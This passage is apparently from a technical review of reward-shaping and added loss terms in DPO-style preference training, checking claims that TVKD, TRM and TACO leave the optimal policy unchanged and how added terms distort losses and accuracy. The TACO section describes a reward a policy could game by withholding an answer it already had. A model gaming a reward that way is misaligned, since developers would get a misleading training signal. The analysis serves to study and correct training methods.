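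The Length Value Model could also provide a harmless term. It estimates the return from a constant reward of −(1 − gamma) for each token still to come, discounted by gamma. With n tokens left, this return is

    −(1 − gamma^n)

It lies between −1 and 0 and gets closer to −1 as the remaining text gets longer.

Using this estimate as a potential preserves the target under two conditions. First, the value must be zero at every finished response. The network can't output zero, because its output is minus a logistic function, and its training loss skips the final state. The developer therefore has to set the final value to zero by hand.

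Second, the shaping must use the training objective's discount, which is usually 1, not the length model's gamma. Otherwise the potentials don't cancel, and because the length values are negative, the leftover terms would reward the policy for writing more.

When both conditions hold, the term can't make the target policy's responses shorter either. A developer who wants shorter responses has to add the length reward itself, which changes the target. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use their model to steer generation and leave reinforcement learning to future work. On a test of writing to an exact length, this steering raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 30.9 to 64.8 out of 100. Their model's estimates are clearly informative, but its value for reward shaping is untested.

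### A teacher's value that either cancels or counts

TVKD takes a value for each partial response from the teacher's logits, written Q(s,a) for next token a:

    V(s) = beta log [ sum over a of exp( Q(s,a) / beta ) ]

It then subtracts alpha times the changes in V from the student's implicit reward inside the DPO loss. Over a whole response, it subtracts

    alpha ( V(x,y) − V(x) )

Kwon and colleagues derive this total in their proof that the optimal policy is unchanged. They argue that the total doesn't depend on the policy's actions because it involves only the start and end states. But in text generation, the end state is the prompt plus the full response, so it depends on every token the policy chose.

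Kwon and colleagues take their value function from the token-level theory of DPO, in which V is zero at every finished response. If that holds here, the teacher's contribution depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within each pair and has no effect on training, whatever alpha is.

Now suppose the teacher's logits determine V(x,y). The term is then a fixed bonus of −alpha V(x,y), up to a constant for each prompt, and the optimum becomes

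    pi_ref(y|x) exp( ( r(x,y) + alpha V(x,y) ) / beta ) / Z(x)

For example, let the teacher's final values be 0 for A and B and 1 for C, with alpha = 0.7. The target moves from (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) to (0.342, 0.557, 0.101), so C becomes almost twice as likely. (The loss in the main text of the paper leaves out the reference policy for simplicity, which removes pi_ref from this formula but doesn't affect the argument.)

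Kwon and colleagues' experiments suggest that the term didn't cancel. Their scores were highest at an alpha of 0.7 and lower on either side. They also used the total of the shaping terms to predict which response in a pair people preferred. The total was right for 25.8% of pairs, compared with 19.6% for log-probabilities. If the term cancelled, both responses would have the same total, so it couldn't rank them.

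These accuracies are odd because they are below the 50% expected from guessing. Taken at face value, they mean the teacher's final value was higher for the rejected response in most pairs, so the term would move the target towards rejected responses.

Another experiment compared V with two other functions of the teacher's output: the gap between its two highest token probabilities, and its average logit. All three trained models ranked 30.23% of test pairs correctly. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers, they scored 3.97 with V, 3.90 with the probability gap and 3.45 with the average logit. If all three terms cancelled, this spread of 0.52 would be noise, and TVKD's lead over DPO is only 0.27. If they didn't cancel, the optimum changed, so Kwon and colleagues can't claim both an unchanged optimum and a benefit from the teacher.

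It is also unclear what V(x,y) measures. DPO training leaves a constant in the teacher's logits at each state undetermined, and V includes that constant. Two teachers that behave identically could therefore give the student different targets.

Kwon and colleagues argue that a teacher's log-probabilities would be unsafe to add because they depend on actions as well as states. This distinction disappears in text, because a partial response plus its next token is the next state. The log-probability of everything written so far is therefore also a potential, with a total of log pi_teacher(y|x). Log-probabilities and V both fail because their totals can differ between responses.

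### Optimal policies that still give correct answers

TRM's original reward v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues combine it with a thinking score q, which comes from a reward model trained on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces. Every trace in those pairs led to a correct answer, and a language model judged which was better organised, more efficient and more logical. The new reward is

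    v × ( 1 − alpha + alpha sigma(q) )

With alpha = 0.2, a wrong answer still earns 0, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1.

Theorem 5.1 of the paper asserts that this preserves the set of optimal policies. To prove it, Zhang and colleagues use the bonus for good reasoning as a potential, which gives a total of

    gamma^T × bonus(x,y) − bonus(x)

The derivation sets the potential to zero at the prompt, so that the total bonus equals the potential of the final response, discounted by gamma^T. This total varies between responses, which contradicts the theorem. For the optimum to stay unchanged, the potential has to be constant across finished responses, but the derivation doesn't restrict it there. Its value at the prompt makes no difference.

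The formal proof goes wrong when it subtracts the potential from the value of every state. A finished response has no future reward, so its value must remain zero, but the subtraction makes it the negative of the bonus. The potential also depends on whether the eventual answer is correct, which a partial response doesn't determine.

A weaker claim is true if there is no drift penalty, the policy can take any form, and every prompt has a correct response. In that case, every policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original one. Any policy that always answers correctly is optimal under the original reward, but the new reward also requires the policy to choose the correct responses with the highest thinking score. This rules out some of the original optimal policies whenever correct responses to the same prompt have different thinking scores.

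This can fail for a model that can't answer everything correctly. Suppose one policy is correct 90% of the time with sigma(q) = 0.1, and another is correct 80% of the time with sigma(q) = 0.9. The first gets an average new reward of 0.738 and the second gets 0.784, so the less accurate policy scores higher. The loss of accuracy is limited because the new reward is always between 0.8v and v. If the most accurate available policy has accuracy p, the policy with the highest new reward has accuracy of at least 0.8p.

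With a KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues include in their objective, the target changes in another way. The new reward is lower for every correct answer and still zero for wrong ones, so for a given beta, wrong answers become more likely under the target. Suppose A and B are correct, C is wrong, and beta is 1. The original target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.572, 0.343 and 0.084. If sigma(q) is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, the probabilities become 0.537, 0.370 and 0.093. When beta is small, the increase in C is negligible, but the shift from A to B is larger.

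Alpha also affects the strength of the bonus less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If every response in a group is correct, the original reward provides no learning signal. In such a group, the thinking scores alone determine the advantages, and alpha cancels because it multiplies both the differences in reward and their standard deviation. The advantages are therefore the same whether alpha is 0.2 or 0.02.

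TACO's reward has a similar effect on the optimum but creates a stranger incentive. Feng and colleagues train a model that can write code to crop or enlarge an image before it answers. They make the model give an immediate answer just before the code runs, and another after it has seen the result and reasoned about it. An answer checker scores each answer 1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first.

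Feng and colleagues describe this as potential-based shaping, with the checker's score as the potential Phi. Their version of the theorem includes the terminal condition. If s_1 is the state before the tool call and s_2 the state after it, the theorem requires three payments:

    [ Phi(s_1) − Phi(x) ] + [ Phi(s_2) − Phi(s_1) ] + [ 0 − Phi(s_2) ] = −Phi(x)

TACO makes only the middle one.

| Answer before the tool | Answer after the tool | TACO's payment | Total with all three payments |
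|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 0 | −Phi(x) |
| wrong | correct | +2 | −Phi(x) |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | −Phi(x) |
| correct | wrong | −2 | −Phi(x) |

If TACO added this bonus to the reward for a correct final answer, the highest-reward responses would still end with a correct answer. But a response that was wrong before the tool call would get more reward than one that was correct throughout, so the policy could increase its reward by withholding an answer it already had.

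Feng and colleagues guard against the opposite trick, in which the model writes its answer early enough for both tests to detect. That raises both scores equally and leaves their difference unchanged. Hiding the answer still increases the difference, because it lowers only the first score. Removing the benefit of hiding it requires both the first and closing terms. With the closing term alone, the total would be −Phi(s_1), which still depends on the reasoning before the tool call.

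TACO's full training method does more than add rewards together. It normalises the tool reward separately within each group and ignores it when it is negative. It also gives parts of the response no credit for the final answer if they didn't affect it. For example, if the model was right both before and after using the tool, the code gets no credit for the correct answer.

Feng and colleagues prove that withholding credit never reverses the sign of any single token's contribution to an update. However, it can reverse the sign of the sum. Contributions of +3 and −2 add up to +1, but removing the first leaves −2.

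Unlike the TRM paper, Feng and colleagues limit their claim. They call their use of the theorem a "soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because of the normalisation and because the immediate answers only approximate a state's value. The missing rewards would remain a problem even with perfect estimates and no normalisation.

### Gains without an unchanged target

All three methods whose claims fail had better benchmark results than their baselines. TVKD's gains are the least certain. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, it scored 3.97 on MT-Bench, compared with 3.70 for DPO and 3.73 for the best other distillation method. On a second dataset, it scored 3.98 to DPO's 3.77. But with a Mistral teacher and a 500-million-parameter student, it scored 3.22 to DPO's 3.21. Kwon and colleagues also tried six values each of alpha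 and beta, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

The evidence for TRM is stronger. Zhang and colleagues trained three models with the correctness reward alone and with the thinking bonus, then tested them on ten benchmarks.

| Model | Science and general reasoning: correctness only | With thinking bonus | Mathematics: correctness only | With thinking bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
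| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9% | 31.1% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9% | 31.8% | 20.4% | 24.2% |

Using a different reward model, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, in the same formula improved every average in the table over correctness alone, but by less than TRM did.

A test without any further training suggests why the thinking bonus helps. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B was right 44.7% of the time with one attempt. When TRM chose the best of 16 attempts, accuracy rose to 64.0%. The thinking score therefore predicts correctness, even though TRM learned only from correct solutions. Moving the target towards responses with high thinking scores can improve accuracy on new problems, even if this changes the optimum.

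TACO averaged 68.1% on twelve image benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier model of its kind. It is less clear how much the tool reward contributed. Feng and colleagues varied its weight between 0.05 and 0.5, and the average stayed between 67.7% and 68.1%. In their main ablation, they replaced the difference between the two answer scores with the sum, and the average on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. This shows that the sum is a bad reward, but it doesn't show how well TACO would do without a tool reward.

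The sum also shows how an added term can do harm, because it rewards the model for stating its answer early. Accuracy during training rose fastest with this reward, but then levelled off and ended below that of ordinary GRPO.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write shaping rewards for agents in small grid worlds, and they state that these rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the optimum. In one task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3% of the time with only the reward for finishing, and 97.6% of the time after the language model had written a shaping reward and revised it using results from short training runs.

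In another task, crossing a room with lava, the agent succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping. The language model's first reward functions lowered this to 38.2%, and the success rate with revised ones was still only 54.4%, although results varied widely between runs. Extra rewards helped greatly when the agent almost never reached the goal without them, but were more likely to reduce its success when it often did.

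## Training losses that fall because of the added term

A preference loss measures how well a score predicts people's labels. In plain DPO the score is the implicit reward, so the loss can fall only if the policy changes. If a developer adds a bonus to the implicit reward, the loss can be low because the bonus predicts the labels, whatever the policy has learned.

### A lower loss before the first update

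DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss on each pair is −log sigma(0) = 0.693. Now suppose a fixed bonus is 1 higher for the preferred response in every pair. The same untrained policy has a loss of −log sigma(1) = 0.313. Writing L(policy, bonus) for the average loss, the apparent improvement over 0.693 splits into two parts:

    0.693 − L(trained, bonus)
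      = [ 0.693 − L(reference, bonus) ] + [ L(reference, bonus) − L(trained, bonus) ]

The first bracket comes entirely from the bonus. Only the second involves training, and even that part can grow while the policy gets worse.

Preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score, has the same problem. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a correct answer, so an untrained DPO policy, which ties on every pair, has an accuracy of 50%. With a bonus, the untrained policy has the bonus's accuracy instead. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Tulu 3 8B ranks 55.4% of pairs correctly, while a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranks 70.0% correctly. A DPO run that used that reward model's score as its bonus would have 70.0% accuracy on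 this benchmark before its first update.

### When the bonus already equals the reward

With a fixed bonus in the loss, training optimizes the policy for the true reward minus the bonus. If the bonus equals the true reward, it already accounts for the preference labels, so the best policy is the untrained reference.

Take a pair in which 75% of people prefer y1. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward difference is log 3, or 1.099. With the true reward as the bonus, the average loss at the start is

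    −0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 = 0.562

A perfect bonus brings the average loss down to the entropy of the labels, the lowest that any score fixed before seeing a label can reach. Individual labels still produce gradients, but these cancel on average. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, to first order, a DPO step changes a response's log-probability in proportion to its true chance of winning minus the chance the model implies. A perfect bonus makes this difference zero, so the log-probability does not change to first order.

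The table shows results for this pair with several bonuses, using beta = 1 and equal reference probabilities. "Plain loss" is the trained policy's loss calculated without the bonus.

| Added to the score | Loss before training | Lowest possible loss | Plain loss of that policy | Its probability of y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.693 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 75.0% |
| 1 for y1 | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.670 | 52.5% |
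| The true reward, 1.099 for y1 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| 2 for y1 | 0.627 | 0.562 | 1.017 | 28.9% |
| 1 for whichever response the label favours | 0.313 | 0.264 | 0.574 | 68.1% |

With a bonus of 2, training lowers the reported loss from 0.627 to 0.562, the same minimum as plain DPO. But the policy's probability of choosing y1 falls from 50% to 28.9%, even though most people prefer y1. The bonus makes y1's advantage in the loss too large, and training compensates by lowering that probability.

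A fixed bonus doesn't change the lowest possible loss if the policy can take any form and each pair has many labels. If a run with a bonus still ends at a lower loss than a run without one, the run without it may have stopped early, or the model may have been unable to represent the optimum. Another common reason is that the dataset has only one label per pair. The loss can then get arbitrarily close to zero, and a bonus that agrees with the labels makes the run start at a lower loss.

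### Subtractions, free parameters and leaked labels

Subtracting a constant such as 0.2 from the loss lowers it by that amount but doesn't change any gradient. If the subtracted quantity depends on the policy, training can reduce the loss by making that quantity larger.

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, add a term to DPO that uses the model's own responses. From their formula for its gradient, the term has the same effect as subtracting

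    lambda (beta_1 − beta_2) KL( pi || pi_ref )

from the DPO loss. Here beta_1 is DPO's usual beta, beta_2 is the drift penalty on the model's own responses, and lambda is the term's weight. In the setting that worked best, beta_1 was larger than beta_2, so the policy could lower the total loss just by moving away from the reference. If the coefficient were 0.01, a divergence of 20 would take 0.2 off the loss without any help from the labels.

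The term may still be useful. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, their model's answers beat the supervised model's 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for DPO. But when they brought beta_2 close to zero, the divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell. The total loss would be a poor way to choose between these settings. Some exploration terms have a related problem, because raising every reward by a constant lowers the loss without changing the policy.

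Free parameters can lower the loss even more easily. If each training pair has its own adjustable number inside the logistic function and the optimiser raises it to 5, the loss on that pair falls to 0.0067 while the policy is still the reference. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proposes, for other reasons, a method called AuxDPO that adds two such variables per pair and a penalty to limit them. This part of the reduction disappears on held-out pairs because they have no fitted numbers.

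In the last row of the table, the bonus uses the label itself. The minimum loss of 0.264 is below the entropy of the labels, which is a sure sign of leakage if the labels are split 75 to 25. Real cases are harder to spot. A developer might train a reward model on a set of preference pairs and then use its scores as a bonus while running DPO on the same pairs. If the reward model has memorised the labels and scores each preferred response 5 higher, the loss starts at 0.0067. The gradient's weight, leaving out beta, also starts at about 0.0067, roughly 75 times smaller than the usual 0.5, so the policy hardly trains. Fitting the reward model on one half of the pairs and training the policy on the other half prevents this.

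### Why losses with different terms aren't comparable

The same untrained policy has a loss of 0.693 under plain DPO, 0.313 with a bonus gap of 1, and 1.313 with a margin of 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses versions of IPO and SLiC (a method with a hinge-shaped loss) that give this policy a loss of 1. The lowest possible loss also varies, and for the 75% pair a margin of 1 raises it from 0.562 to 0.993.

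Comparing even two plain DPO losses can be misleading if they use different values of beta. A policy that has widened the gap between the responses' log-probabilities by 2 has a loss of 0.598 at beta = 0.1 and 0.313 at beta = 0.5. To compare two methods, both policies have to be scored with the same formula, preferably something other than a preference loss.

### Falling likelihood of the preferred response

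Plain DPO has no added term, but its loss can still fall while the model becomes less likely to give the preferred responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It happens when the likelihood of the rejected response falls faster than that of the preferred one. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be as good as the preferred one or much worse.

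Each run of their simplest experiment used one prompt and one-token answers. They first gave models with 1 to 8 billion parameters supervised training on the preferred tokens, then trained them with DPO. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and raised the probability of "Yes".

A model scores each token by comparing its internal state with that token's vector, and tokens with related meanings often have similar vectors. A DPO step that trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two vectors have in common, and the remaining direction may raise the score of some third token more than that of "No".

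For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states and used it to select groups of 512 pairs. DPO lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses more in groups where the two responses in each pair were more similar, and raised it in the least similar groups. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the effect.

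Displacement can cause safety training to make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer unsafe prompts twice, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, so most pairs were very similar. Training with DPO lowered the loss on these pairs, but the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term to the loss also raised them, but by less.

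Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give an exact condition for a small step on one pair. Write s_w and s_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Under DPO, the preferred response's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

    |s_w|² − s_w · s_l

so it falls whenever the dot product exceeds |s_w|². The bonus gap doesn't appear in this expression. A fixed bonus inside the logistic function multiplies the whole expression by a different positive weight, which changes how fast the likelihood moves at that point but not whether it falls. Over many steps and many pairs a bonus can still alter the path, since it changes which pairs have the most influence.

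More recent work confirms that the decline is widespread. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds it on test data as well as training data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in every later epoch. After one epoch, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time. That rate fell to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four. With their alternative loss, which strengthens the penalty on a response as its probability falls, the rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, which avoided the collapse but was not much of an improvement over the starting model.

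But a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is not always a bad sign. If the reference policy was trained on those responses, they resemble its own samples, and their average log-probability has to fall when the trained policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates first rose as this likelihood fell, and only later declined. The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups have seen DPO lower performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and the lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

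### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most of the public preference-trained models they tested gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in fewer than 60% of pairs. On AlpacaFarm's validation data, Zephyr-7B-DPO did so in 42% of pairs, or 54% with probabilities adjusted for length. This measure uses the policy's own probabilities and not its implicit reward.

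The target policy need not rank every pair correctly either, because it starts from the reference policy's odds. Chen, Malladi and colleagues therefore calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect training would achieve, and got a median of 99% for Zephyr across different values of beta. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near certainty, and a handful of people can agree by chance. Still, chance agreement seems unlikely to account for a gap of 57 points.

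They then tracked DPO training on the Anthropic comparisons, using three models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the run they describe most fully, with Pythia 2.8B, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. Most of the reduction in loss came from widening the gaps in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

Their Theorem 4.1 explains why. Let c be the log of how many times likelier the reference policy makes the rejected response. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when

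    DPO loss on the pair ≤ −log sigma( beta c )

Long responses can easily reach c = 10. At that value, with beta = 0.1, the loss on a pair must fall from 0.693 to 0.313 for the pair to be corrected. A bonus gap of 1 makes the loss 0.313 before training starts, so a developer using this threshold would wrongly conclude that training had corrected the pair. With the bonus included, the correct threshold is 0.127.

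Ranking more pairs correctly doesn't guarantee better answers. In the same study, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, then win rate fell while accuracy and test loss continued to improve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and SLiC on three model sizes with seven values of beta each. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy was clearly related to GPT-4's judgments of the summaries. Runs with a weak drift penalty often peaked after a quarter of the data.

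One problem is that many policies can have the same loss. Suppose a dataset compares y1 with y2 twice, with each preferred once, and does not include y3. If the reference policy gives y1 and y2 equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability has the minimum loss, including one that gives nearly all its probability to y3.

He and colleagues found the same divergence in 2026 with a newer model. DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising as the policy drifted, but its win rate peaked and then fell. Accuracy also stopped improving at about half the available labels, while the win rate kept rising with more labels. Developers still report accuracy as evidence that DPO worked. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for producing advertising videos, reports that accuracy rose from 50.18% to 57.41%. The baseline was scored by sequence likelihood and the trained model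 by implicit reward, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Checks on an added term

The easiest check is to compute the trained policy's plain DPO loss, without the added term, on held-out pairs. In the table, bonuses of 1 and 2 both end with a reported loss of 0.562, but the plain losses are 0.670 and 1.017. A plain loss above 0.693 means that the policy's implicit reward predicts the labels worse than it did before training. That may be acceptable if the developer wanted to depart from the labels, for instance to make a model safer than its annotators asked for, but the developer then needs to measure safety directly, because the reported loss is not evidence of success.

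Evaluating the reference policy's loss with the term included takes just as little compute and shows how much the term lowers the loss before any training. With the bonus of 1 in the table, that loss is 0.563 and the final loss is 0.562, so the bonus accounts for nearly all of the drop from 0.693.

As a placebo test, the developer can shuffle the bonus values among responses and train again with the same settings. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the bonuses but breaks their connection to quality. The shuffled bonus should not give the same head start in the loss, since a gap that is +1 or −1 at random gives an average starting loss of 0.813. If the placebo model is still judged equally good, the real bonus probably helped by changing the size of the updates rather than by carrying information about quality. If the margin varies between pairs, a second placebo with a constant margin of the same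 average can test whether the variation matters.

To find out whether the term moves the target, one can sample perhaps 16 responses to each prompt, add up the term over each complete response, and measure the spread between the largest and smallest totals. If the spread is zero over all possible responses to each prompt, the term leaves the target unchanged. When this is true of a fixed term in an offline pairwise loss, any difference between runs with and without it must come from randomness or a mistake in the code. If the spread is not zero, dividing it by beta gives a limit on how far the term can move the target. The sample can miss responses with extreme totals, so the true spread may be larger than the measured one.

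A developer also needs people or a judge model to compare answers, because none of these checks establishes that the answers are better. The policies compared need to have drifted equally far from the reference, as measured by KL divergence, which is easy to estimate from the trained policy's own samples. Training each method at several values of beta gives a curve of win rate against KL. If the curves with and without the term coincide, changing beta would have had the same effect as adding the term.

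Comparing one finished model from each method can easily mislead, because which method looks better can depend on where each run stops. He and colleagues compared DPO with a form of RLHF on the same data. DPO had the higher win rate at small divergences, but its win rate later declined, while the RLHF model was still improving at the end of the range they tested.

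## Likelihood, entropy and length terms

A bonus inside a preference loss acts only through the difference between two responses. A term added to the loss has its own gradient, so it can make one response more likely or spread probability over more responses, regardless of which response the labels favour. Length penalties usually go into the reward, though developers add them for similar practical reasons. They can move the target much further than you would expect from their size.

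### When a term beside the loss leaves the optimum alone

Let L(pi) be the original loss and c R(pi) the added term, with c positive. Suppose L has a single minimiser pi*. Then pi* remains the minimiser of the total if R has the same value for every policy, or if R is also smallest at pi*. If neither is true, training can still approach pi* as the dataset grows, provided c shrinks towards zero.

For smooth losses there is little room for other exceptions. At pi* the slope of L is zero in every direction that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, so the slope of the total there is c times the slope of R. Unless R is also flat at pi*, a small step lowers the total, and the optimum moves however small c is. A small c does limit the harm. The new optimum pi_c has a total no higher than that of pi*, and rearranging gives

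    L(pi_c) − L(pi*) ≤ c [ R(pi*) − R(pi_c) ]

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single minimiser if there are unlimited labels and people compare every pair of responses. With few labels it can have many, and then R may only select among them. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 and whose probabilities under the reference policy are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset's only label marks a as better than b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, however the rest is divided between a and c, so a policy can minimise the loss while giving half its probability to c, the worst response. Adding −log pi(a) to the loss singles out the policy that always answers a.

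That policy minimises both parts, so the weight of the added term doesn't matter. It still isn't the target policy, which is (0.592, 0.359, 0.048) with beta = 1 and the true rewards. No method could work out that target from one label.

### Supervised terms on the preferred response

The most common term added to a DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response, which counteracts likelihood displacement. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* to train Llama-2-70B-Chat on reasoning problems. They sampled 30 solutions for each problem in GSM8K and paired correct ones with wrong ones. They then trained on the DPO loss, with beta = 0.1, plus the term divided by the response's length, with weight alpha = 1. The trained model generated the pairs and served as the reference policy for the next round. The table compares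 test accuracy after one round with the results of DPO alone and supervised training alone on the same kind of data.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised, on correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the supervised term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

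On GSM8K, combining supervised training with DPO did much better than either one did by itself. On MATH, supervised training alone accounts for most of the gain. Doing the supervised training first and DPO afterwards didn't help (60.3% on GSM8K), so the two losses have to be applied together. Four rounds of the combined training brought GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%.

In this setting, the supervised term can select among the policies that minimise the DPO loss. A correct solution always beats a wrong one, so the labels never disagree, and the DPO loss can approach zero as long as the wrong solutions become unlikely enough relative to the correct ones. The supervised term is smallest for a policy that produces only the correct solutions in the dataset, and that policy also brings the DPO loss to zero. Dividing the supervised term by length changes which of these policies it selects. If two correct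 solutions appear equally often and one is half as long as the other, the shorter one ends up twice as likely.

Preference labels from people do disagree, and then the term moves the target. Write q(y) for the share of all comparisons that response y wins, and w(y) for the share that the implicit rewards predict it will win. Without the division by length, setting the gradient of the combined loss to zero gives, for every response,

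    beta ( w(y) − q(y) ) + alpha ( pi(y|x) − q(y) ) = 0

At the target policy, w equals q, so the first part vanishes. The second part vanishes only if the target gives each response a probability equal to its share of wins. In the running example, if people compare all three pairs equally often, those shares are 0.333 for A, 0.537 for B and 0.129 for C. The term pulls the policy towards these shares, with strength alpha/beta relative to the preference loss.

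| beta | Supervised term | Optimal policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) |
| 1 | alpha = 1 | (0.360, 0.560, 0.080) |
| 0.1 | none | (0.000, 1.000, 0.000) |
| 0.1 | alpha = 1 | (0.334, 0.556, 0.110) |
| 0.1 | alpha = 1, divided by a length of 200 tokens | (0.001, 0.999, 0.000) |

At beta = 0.1, the undivided term cancels most of the preference loss's effect. B has a probability above 99.9% under the target policy, but only 55.6% at the optimum of the combined objective.

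Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object to the term on related grounds. The combined gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response with a weight of

    beta × sigma( r_hat(x,y_l) − r_hat(x,y_w) ) + alpha

As the policy learns the pair, DPO's weight shrinks, while alpha stays constant. With beta = 0.1 and alpha = 1, they calculate that the supervised weight is at least ten times as large as DPO's from the start. But Pang's formula, unlike theirs, divides the supervised term by response length, so for a response of 200 tokens its supervised weight is 0.005, while DPO's starts at 0.05. The supervised weight becomes the larger one only after the preferred response leads by about 2.9 in implicit reward. Anyone who copies a value of alpha from a paper needs to know which formula it belongs to.

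Pang and colleagues prove no guarantee and limit their claim to responses sampled mostly from the previous version of the model. They consider it unclear whether the term is necessary if other models wrote the responses. Developers still use the term. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trains with the same loss and finds that it beats plain DPO at making a model less sycophantic. *AIPO* (2024) adds the term to a different variant of DPO to slow abrupt changes in the policy, although that variant's performance had been improving while the likelihood of both responses fell.

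### The supervised term as protection against a wrong reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues derive the same kind of term from a worst-case argument. A reward fitted to limited data may be far too high for responses that the data barely covers, so they look for the policy that does best against a pessimistic reward. For each policy, an imagined adversary picks the reward r that minimises

    eta × [ (average of r under pi) − (average of r under pi_base) − beta KL( pi || pi_ref ) ] + (preference loss of r)

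Here pi_base is a fixed baseline policy and eta sets how pessimistic the adversary can be. The adversary chooses rewards that give the policy a low score, but a penalty discourages rewards that fit the labels poorly. Because the baseline's average reward is subtracted, adding a constant to all rewards does not change the objective.

The problem becomes practical in two steps. Under conditions on the set of possible rewards, one can choose the reward first and the policy second without changing the solution. The best policy for a given reward is then the familiar optimum, whose objective value is beta log Z(x). Writing r as the implicit reward of that policy plus beta log Z(x), the Z terms cancel, and what remains is

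    (DPO loss) − eta × beta × (average of log pi(y|x) over responses from pi_base)

up to a constant. If the baseline produces the preferred responses in the dataset, this is DPO with a supervised term. With the opposite sign, a similar construction gives value-incentivised preference optimisation, an exploration method.

The theorem guarantees that, with N comparisons, the trained policy's average true reward, with no drift penalty subtracted, falls short of a benchmark policy's by at most a constant divided by √N. The benchmark can be any policy that the dataset covers well enough, meaning that a reward accurate on the dataset's comparisons is also accurate when comparing the benchmark with the baseline. It need not be the target policy. The theorem also sets both eta and beta proportional to 1/√N, so the supervised term's weight falls as 1/N and the drift penalty disappears in the limit.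 The theorem therefore doesn't show that the supervised term preserves the target for a fixed beta.

The constant is also large. It contains the factor (1 + exp(r_max))², where rewards lie between 0 and r_max. For r_max = 5, this factor is about 22,300. Even if every other factor in the bound were 1 and the benchmark equalled the reference policy, the bound would need about 7.5 million comparisons to fall below 5, the largest possible shortfall. The theorem explains why the term might help, but gives little indication of how much it helps with a realistic number of comparisons.

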